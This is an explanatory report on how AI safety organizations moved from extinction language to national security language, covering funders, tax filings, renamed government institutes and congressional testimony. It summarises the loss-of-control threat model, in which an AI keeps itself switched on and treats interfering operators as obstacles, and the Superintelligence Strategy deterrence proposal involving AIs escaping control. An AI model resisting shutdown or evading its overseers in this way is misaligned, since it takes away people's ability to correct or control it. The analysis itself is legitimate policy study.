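# How AI safety organizations moved from existential-risk language to national security language

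## The organizations, their earlier language and why it became costly

AI safety organizations are research groups, campaigns, think tanks and donors that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most are American, and a smaller number are British. In 2023 the best known of them described AI as a danger to the whole human species and asked governments to treat it that way. By 2026 many were talking instead about national security, competition with China, and the protection of children, workers and consumers. Between those years, the older language drew opposition from both sides of US politics, and the British and US governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of a government AI institute.

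The central term of the older vocabulary is existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the usual worry is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets out the standard reasoning. Developers give a system a goal, and a capable enough system works out subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and controlling its surroundings. People who try to interfere then become obstacles. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Brookings accepted the argument but thought the danger remote and other harms more urgent. That view relied on a slowdown in AI progress that did not last.

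"Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Opponents apply it both to those who think catastrophe is nearly certain and to those who think the chance is modest but worth guarding against.

### Charities, lobbying arms, think tanks and funders

The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits that run public campaigns alongside other work. Think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security write reports and brief officials. RAND has worked for the US military since the 1940s and used security language long before anyone there wrote about AI. A shift to that language is therefore more significant in a campaign group than in a think tank like RAND.

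US tax law affects how much each group can lobby. Most are 501(c)(3) charities, named after a section of the tax code, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the IRS, the federal tax agency, does not let them make lobbying a substantial part of their activities. Lobbying here means contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. Educational work on policy and attempts to influence an executive agency do not count, so a charity can publish a study of AI risk or ask the Commerce Department for stricter testing without using up its lobbying allowance.

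A 501(c)(4) social welfare organization has no such limit. The IRS allows it to lobby as its primary activity, provided the legislation serves its social purpose. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that it may also do some election work, which the law forbids charities to do at all. However, its donors get no tax deduction, according to the legal publisher Nolo. Groups that want the advantages of both often run a charity for research and education alongside a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

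Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its link with AI safety runs largely through one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It chooses causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much more money would help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These criteria help explain why AI came out near the top. A threat to everyone alive scores high on importance even at low odds, and few other donors cared about the field when Open Philanthropy started funding it in 2015, seven years before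 ChatGPT.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gave the size of the main grants up to that point:

| Recipient | Kind of organization | Money from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company, then a nonprofit | $30 million, 2017 |
| CSET | Think tank | $55 million before its 2019 launch; $42 million, 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowship program | Nearly $3 million, 2022 |
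| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy nonprofit | $5.2 million, late 2022 |
| RAND | Think tank | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, spring 2023 |

The dependence has lasted. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. Groups that wanted distance from EA could change their websites much more easily than they could replace this funding.

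### The high point of extinction language

Two short texts in the spring of 2023 brought the older language to its widest audience. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Its best-known passage is a series of questions ending with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter also mentioned propaganda and job losses, and it called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, watermarks and liability for harm. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within a week, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A copy the institute made on May 5 shows 27,565,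 and the total later passed 31,000.

The second text was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on May 30, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside comparable risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, sitting congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

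The sentence proposed no law, which must have made it easier for the heads of competing companies to sign. Its purpose was to make the subject respectable. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that the sentence would move AI x-risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking extreme.

Even then the language was mixed. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety described its mission as "reducing societal-scale risk from AI", a description that didn't mention extinction, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate dangers. Comparisons with later years have to account for this mix. The language of 2023 was distinctive because it made extinction the headline and presented the danger as shared by the whole world. Hendrycks called for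 global action modeled on cooperation over nuclear weapons, and Chinese signatories were an asset.

### How the language became costly

The trouble began that October, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through the little-known Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to build advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The practice was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

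Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in the article that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks but would not require any particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page.

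RAND faced similar scrutiny. In April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said the draft was not final and that funders had no influence on its findings.

The complaint was about who was paying and what Congress might neglect while it listened to warnings about extinction. It doesn't show that those warnings had failed with their audience. Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

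Press coverage of EA ties widened in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board, whose outside members all had EA connections, fired chief executive Sam Altman and lost the power struggle that followed. A second Politico story tied RAND researchers to the reporting rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A VentureBeat reporter who had just written about protecting AI models from theft then realized that the experts in the article, at RAND and Anthropic, had EA ties it had not mentioned. One of them, RAND's Sella Nevo, was not surprised, because EA had until recently been one of the main communities working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably encountered it. Nevo also said that the order's rules on securing models came from earlier White House commitments. The VentureBeat article was about terrorists and hostile states stealing AI models,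 which shows that using security language in 2023 did not protect a group from questions about EA.

The word "safety" was the next political liability. Biden's order led to a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for taking AI catastrophe seriously, became its head of AI safety. In response, The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called him a leader of effective altruism, linked the movement to the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and accused Biden of weaponizing a neutral agency. Criticism also came from outside conservative media. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the same appointment and the same donor.

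Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, also took up the funding story. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes 2024 letters in which Cruz argued that outside-funded fellows were shaping federal policy to benefit their funders, and named Moskovitz. Trump officials attacked EA again in September 2026.

By April 2025, Senator Cruz was accusing one AI policy nonprofit of pushing "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he saw as the Biden administration's censorship on race and gender (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). According to Kraus, officials and companies had used "AI safety" for work on misinformation and diversity as well as catastrophe, and some Republicans came to hear the phrase as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Republicans now suspected the x-risk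 groups of policing bias, though Raji and others had faulted those groups for ignoring it.

President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that a small group including the venture capitalist David Sacks would write a replacement plan. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Opening with effective altruism, extinction or Biden's safety institute was now a poor way for a group to introduce itself to the administration.

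Trump was only part of the cause, because fear of missing out on an industry was already a factor before the US election. Kraus notes that France, which had pushed to bring general-purpose AI under European Union law, turned against regulating it in late 2023, as its own startup Mistral was growing.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain moved first. On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also said the institute "will not focus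 on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

That was partly true. eWeek noted that the institute's stated goal in 2023 had been to "explore all the risks", including social harms, and Kraus points to an early pledge to study bias and misinformation. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) assigned those topics to other programs in the same department. But he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, which is the worry about losing control of AI. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI follow human intent and stay under human control, and it has since brought the fund's total to £27 million. So the British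 institute continued to address the concern that had driven the x-risk groups after it dropped "safety" from its name.

The American change, on June 3, 2025, went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact in government. OpenAI had asked in March for something close to this, a single "front door". The new tasks were:

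- voluntary testing agreements with companies, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assessments of rival countries' AI systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence;
- resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Unlike London, the department did not list topics to drop. Lutnick said only that censorship and regulation would no longer limit innovators. Still, none of the tasks mentions loss of control, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that nobody has yet seen in full.

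Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) described the change as a turn toward speed and competitiveness, away from the institute's founding premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". The center's list of tasks supports both readings, because it still includes testing models for dangerous capabilities but gives different reasons for doing so. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the center (Fortune, 2026).

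In his announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The government he served preferred the language of security, but he was already accusing others of using it as a cover. The accusation bore directly on the AI safety groups that were then adopting the same language.

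## What changed in websites, filings and testimony

Lutnick named nobody, so his accusation can only be tested against particular groups and particular texts. An organization's language can shift in four ways:

- It drops a term, as when people stop calling themselves effective altruists.
- It substitutes one term for another in the same kind of text, such as a mission statement.
- Its people or allies found a new organization that uses the new vocabulary from its first day.
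- It uses different words for different audiences at the same time.

Showing that a group dropped or replaced a term requires a dated text from before the change and another from after. Most organizations don't date their web pages, so tax returns are more useful. Most tax-exempt groups in the United States file a version of Form 990 every year, and the full form includes a public description of their mission. New organizations have no older wording to compare with. A group that speaks differently to donors and legislators may not have changed at all.

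### The Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement in May 2023 and set up a 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that July. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the aim was "to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". From the New World's *The past and future of AI safety*, which is critical of the group, quotes the remark. Dan Hendrycks is director of the center and president of the fund.

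The CAIS Action Fund says on its home page that its purpose is to promote policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect the country from security threats posed by AI. It proposes to bring lawmakers, business leaders and security experts together to raise awareness of both. The page does not contain the terms "extinction" or "loss of control."

The CAIS Action Fund's detailed program, *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, begins with Taiwan. The fund argues that American AI depends almost entirely on Taiwanese chip factories, so a Chinese invasion would leave US computing capacity far behind China's, which would keep growing. It therefore wants federal money for chipmaking, easier immigration for skilled workers and faster permits. To keep advanced chips "in the right hands", it supports stricter enforcement of export controls, a chip registry, and hardware that disables a chip if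 it ends up in an unauthorized country. To guard against misuse, it supports protecting whistleblowers and requiring providers of advanced models to know who their customers are. Its last priority is international cooperation under American leadership.

This program focuses on competing with China and keeping AI away from attackers, and it never mentions existential risk. The background of the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, may partly explain the emphasis. He is a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

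The CAIS Action Fund still uses a wider phrase elsewhere on its site. Its appeal for donations asks readers to help "reduce global-scale risk from artificial intelligence", and *Action Fund Team* describes the staff as committed to "minimizing its global-scale risks". The fund uses the phrase with policy readers too. Its page of policy priorities opens with "global-scale risks", but turns to Taiwan without explaining the term.

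Unlike the website, the fund's tax returns are dated. In its return for 2023, republished on the nonprofit filings site Intellispect, the fund said it promotes federal and state policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". The return for 2024, available on a similar site, Siviq, has the same sentence. By then the fund had grown from almost nothing to spending $2.4 million a year, about a fifth of it on outside lobbyists. It had also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models.

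The table sets these texts beside the parent group's announcements of May 2023.

| Text | Date | Audience | Danger named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety press release | May 30, 2023 | Press and public | "Risk of extinction from AI" | "Global action", on the model of nuclear risk |
| *Statement on AI Extinction*, forum post | May 30, 2023 | People already interested in AI risk | "AI x-risk" | Wider public discussion |
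| Action Fund tax return, on Intellispect | Tax year 2023 | IRS and public record | "Societal-scale risks" | Federal and state policy |
| Action Fund tax return, on Siviq | Tax year 2024 | IRS and public record | "Societal-scale risks" | The same, plus SB 1047 |
| CAIS Action Fund mission, home page | Undated | Policymakers and other visitors | Security threats; loss of the US lead | Chip factories, export controls, limits on misuse, US-led cooperation |
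| CAIS Action Fund appeal, home page | Undated | Donors | "Global-scale risk" | A donation |

The fund most likely replaced its mission statement between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, rather than keeping two at once, but no dated text proves it. In its returns, the fund began with its parent's vocabulary and still used it in the filing for 2024. The new mission appears only on the undated website, whose priorities page calls for American leadership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments agreed to form that network in May 2024, and the US institute lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, so the page probably dates from that period. The website may therefore overlap with the return for 2024, but organizations tend to copy the mission line from one year's form to the next without much thought.

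The parent group, the Center for AI Safety, has changed its language much less. It still gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", almost the same words as in its 2023 press release. It also describes AI risk as a global priority "ranking alongside pandemics and nuclear war". That closely follows its 2023 Statement on AI Risk, with "AI risk" in place of "the risk of extinction from AI".

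In 2023 the group chose its words by audience, writing of "extinction" for the press, "x-risk" for the forums and "catastrophic" risks for researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or states, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AI. Calvin used different language again in the 2024 California campaign. In a press release quoted by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, he praised the state for balancing "AI innovation with safety" through "common sense legal standards".

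So the fund's concern with misuse is old, but its treatment of the race with China is new. Hendrycks and his co-authors listed racing among the causes of catastrophe, and in TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* he gave an 80% chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. On the fund's priorities page, the danger is that America might fall behind. The two positions can be reconciled, and Hendrycks tried to do so in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on deterrence between states. But the fund's website doesn't mention that its president regards the race itself as a likely cause of disaster.

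### Mark Beall's two races

Congressional testimony is easier to interpret than a website because it has a date and a known audience. On June 25, 2025, three weeks after the Commerce Department renamed the US institute, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His opening statement, published by the House, uses both existential-risk and national security language within a few minutes.

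Beall began with the committee's own concern, the AI race with China. He said he was grateful for the endless headlines about it because they showed that the country had partly woken up to "the existential challenge in front of us". But he said the United States was actually in two races. The first was for commercial dominance, a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. He described the second, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation".

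Beall attributed the danger both to hostile states and to the technology itself. He warned that superintelligence could bring an existential crisis if "any nation", particularly a hostile one, built it under present conditions. Such systems, he said, might destroy electrical grids, develop incurable viruses or empty every bank account, either "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". The first condition is a conventional security threat, but the second could include loss of control, although Beall did not use that term.

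Beall's recommendations were to protect, promote and prepare. Protecting meant stopping the Chinese military from buying or stealing American technology. Promoting meant "deregulation and acceleration", so that AI would reach soldiers and intelligence officers in days rather than the months or years it had taken. Preparing was for the other race, which "cannot be won – only survived". For that race, he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

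Beall's statement does not fit well with the idea that advocates replaced warnings about extinction with warnings about China. He kept the extinction claim, placing it between the committee's own worry and a closing promise that America could win the commercial race. He called both the Chinese challenge and superintelligence "existential", so a member of Congress who heard only the first use could have come away with a much more ordinary message. But he presented the whole argument, including the part about negotiating with China, which would not obviously have pleased that committee.

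Beall's two races are also harder to separate than he suggested in his speech. The same companies and chips are involved in both, and he did not explain how the government could speed up one while restraining the other.

### New groups with new vocabularies

Public First Action is the largest example of a group that used different language from the start. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, created the group and its super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* presents the super PACs as a counterweight to those backed by the technology industry.

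At the launch, Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity", according to danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. When the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* quoted Stewart on protecting children, defending American workers and keeping technology from "adversaries like China". Stewart's list omits humanity, but this is weak evidence of a change because the two speakers came from different parties. In the same announcement, Carson said that politicians no longer took a risk by "championing AI safety".

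The group favors the word "safeguards". Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the group aims, according to its website, to "educate Americans on key AI issues" and advance policies that support safeguards. It varies the wording by party. The super PAC that backs Republicans is called Defending Our Values, and the one that backs Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy. Tailoring names to each party is ordinary in American campaigns, and these names would suit almost any cause.

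Some people in the movement have publicly argued for this approach. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins its case for regulation with the point that companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will reach everyone. It appeals to a democratic principle: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room."

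The American Security Fund combines a national security mission with the older purpose of promoting AI safety. In a funding proposal, its sister charity, the American Security Foundation, describes the fund's work as confronting "emerging threats to our national security" and protecting American technological leadership. In the same proposal, the foundation requests $2.25 million over three years for an "AI safety communications hub" that would bring different groups together, "professionalize narratives" and make AI safety a "mainstream, non-partisan concern".

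Prospective donors therefore saw both vocabularies in the fund's proposal. The proposal is only indirect evidence of how the fund talks to officials. But the fund was raising money to spread the phrase "AI safety", which suggests that not everyone who adopts a security name wants to retire it.

The names "Americans for Responsible Innovation", "the Alliance for Secure AI" and "the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy" aren't evidence that these organizations once spoke differently, though their founders may have chosen them to reassure officials. Encode is a better example of an organization dropping a term. It co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice and has since removed "Justice" from its name. That word came from the vocabulary of civil rights, which Republicans had come to associate with AI safety, and had nothing to do with extinction.

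### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

The field's largest funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Critics had spent the previous two years using its old name as shorthand for hidden influence, but the organization gave other reasons for the change. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that for most of its history it had worked as something like outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation. It now advised many donors, but outsiders still treated it and Good Ventures as the same thing.

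Open Philanthropy also had smaller reasons to change its name. People confused it with better-known organizations. "Open" had referred partly to its unusual transparency, including notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which it stopped publishing as it grew. Its leaders debated a change in February 2025 and hired a naming agency. They liked "Coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, and because the word contains "efficient", which suggests cost-effectiveness.

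Coefficient Giving's funding figures support the main explanation for its name change. It directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it announced the new name. It also changed how it operates by turning its programs into funds that outside donors can join.

Neither announcement mentions effective altruism or political criticism. The omission could be tactful, but the organization did not hide its origins. It put both names in the headline of its chief executive's essay, credited Good Ventures with its achievements, and kept its mission and its method of choosing causes. It still writes of "global catastrophic risk" and describes its AI work as "safety and security". Critics can trace its money as easily as before. If the organization wanted to escape the association with effective altruism, it made a halfhearted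 attempt. The stated reasons are enough to explain the name change.

### Security language before 2023

Much of the national security language is older than the extinction statement. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Technology companies soon began using that fear. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

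In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips.

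People interested in existential risk helped bring this about. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the controls. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked with Schmidt's commission and became head of RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy was funding CSET throughout. Matheny and his colleagues already used security language in their work and did not need a hostile administration to push them towards it.

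Existential-risk thinking and national security thinking grew closer after ChatGPT's release. Some officials came to believe that AI with general human abilities was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a lasting advantage over all others. Those ideas had circulated for years among people who worried about superintelligence. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a RAND draft.

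The claim that AI safety groups adopted security language after 2023 is true of the Action Fund, which took it up within about two years of its founding, but not of CSET, RAND and the advocates of chip controls, who had used it all along. The timing also suggests that Trump's return doesn't explain the whole shift. Before the 2024 election, while the outcome of SB 1047 was still unknown, From the New World was already accusing effective altruists of recasting their case for slowing AI at the national level.

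### Groups that kept the old words, and the turn against effective altruism

Some organizations kept their existential-risk language. The AI Safety and Governance Fund is a 501(c)(4) and can lobby like the Action Fund, yet its website opens with the words "AI could end humanity", so legal form does not determine an organization's vocabulary. The fund wants AI development that "doesn't kill everyone", and its site has a chatbot that argues the point with visitors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since long before ChatGPT, also kept extinction central to its message. The Center for AI Policy openly lobbied Congress for strong safety laws.

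The label "effective altruist" has fared worse than the word "extinction". *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post by a worried insider, describes people who once used the label and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". It says that to those in the know, this looks less like a trend than "a tidal wave". According to the post, the movement had pointed these people to the right problem, but they now wanted political alliances too large for "a niche ideology". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that many people dropped the label because they no longer found it useful, without adopting another ideology in its place.

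By the fall of 2026, silence had given way to attack in one prominent publication, AI Frontiers, an online magazine of expert commentary. The Center for AI Safety announced the magazine in *AI Safety Newsletter 51* and funds it (AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*). On September 9, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Dan Hendrycks, published an essay there called *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) on the influence of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing.

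Hendrycks argues that a utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans to other sentient beings. If AI systems were sentient and could produce more happiness than people from the same amount of electricity, utilitarianism would favor giving them the resources. Someone who believed this might accept a risk of human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. Hendrycks links this outlook to effective altruism, names senior people at Anthropic with ties to the movement, and calls their influence "a severe insider threat". He wants the government to eventually block that influence.

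The essay even criticizes the movement's central term, "existential risk". Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, he writes, sometimes distinguished x-risk, a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. By that definition, a future in which contented AIs had replaced everyone would be a disaster for humanity but hardly an x-risk. The essay's objection is that the old vocabulary gives too little weight to human extinction, which is the opposite of Washington's objection.

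His evidence about individuals is thin. Much of it consists of marriages, a shared house and past membership in a movement, and he concedes that possibly none of the people he names endorse human extinction. To show how common the attitude is, he relies on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept replacement by morally superior machines.

Two weeks later, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The administration accused effective altruists of exaggerating the danger of AI, while Hendrycks accused them of being part of that danger.

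On November 19, the magazine published a second article, with a stronger title. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and called on "humanists" to take the lead. The magazine publishes outside contributors, so Williams's view is not necessarily the center's. Hendrycks's essay is harder to separate from the organization he runs, which had itself taken money from Open Philanthropy.

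## The case that security language is accurate and reaches decision-makers

Dan Hendrycks co-wrote one of the most detailed arguments for treating AI as a national security problem. People who hold this view think security language describes their real worry rather than disguising it. They argue that advanced AI is a security matter, that officials act on threats their institutions already know how to handle, and that it is normal for advocates to stress a true reason that their listeners share.

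On the first premise, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) identifies three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. The paper's example of terrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite having little expertise. The paper warns that a similar group with an AI adviser could make an engineered virus. Attackers would have the advantage, because cures take a long time to develop and the software that runs power and water systems can go unpatched for years.

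The second premise is that governments can act faster on security problems because they already have tools for them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses sensitive exports. Hendrycks and his co-authors want sellers of advanced AI chips to apply to it for licenses, and they expect this to happen fast because it "relies on familiar infrastructure". No agency has comparable tools for preventing human extinction. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, Hendrycks also said that AI might become a much bigger public issue by mid-2025, and that when people then asked what to do, he wanted there to be "at least something lying around".

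The third premise is that reframing is honest translation. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 forum post, described arguments its writers had been pitching to Republican lawmakers for months in case Donald Trump won. In their own survey, fewer than 2% of effective altruists and alignment researchers had identified as conservative. They concluded that the field had neglected how to explain its concerns to the party about to take power.

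Even groups that lead with extinction risk use a version of this argument. MIRI told the White House in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI poses existential risks, and added that its recommendations would improve American policy whatever the reader thought about extinction.

If security language is a translation of existential-risk language, it should change the reasons given for a policy request but not the request itself. A reader can test this by comparing what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends with what its supporters later asked the government to do, and comparing both with what extinction-focused groups wanted.

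### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The central proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The argument has five steps:

1. A state hands AI research over to AI systems, hoping to reach superintelligence first. The authors call this an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.
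2. The state then either loses control of the result, which endangers everyone, or keeps control and gains power that no rival can resist. It might, for example, learn to track every nuclear submarine.
3. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes.
4. They have the means to stop it. They can spy on the developers, secretly spoil the training of a model, attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and in the last resort bomb it. Putting the data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.
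5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the attempt.

The second step makes the argument useful in Washington. An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still accept the rest of the argument, because a rival's success would be frightening enough. Most earlier arguments that AI could cause human extinction depended on the listener first believing that humans might lose control of it.

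*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states maintain the standoff. Governments would make clear which acts of sabotage could follow which provocations, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that no state attacks a facility that only runs chatbots. Later, if tensions eased, several countries might jointly supervise a slow recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and share the benefits.

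It is less clear whether this deterrence exists yet. The abstract of "Superintelligence Strategy" says MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". But on the Lawfare podcast two weeks later, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not think the idea had been on China's radar. The podcast account is more believable, and it weakens the proposal, because a threat deters only those who know about it. "Superintelligence Strategy" also lists the choice of escalation thresholds among the problems with no clean solution. Unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognize, the moment when AI-assisted research becomes fully autonomous may be hard to identify even inside the laboratory.

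Still, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue for restraint by the United States as well as China. On security grounds, they oppose the "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence that a congressional commission on China proposed in November 2024, arguing that satellites would spot the site and China would sabotage the work before it could succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

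### Chips, model weights and competition

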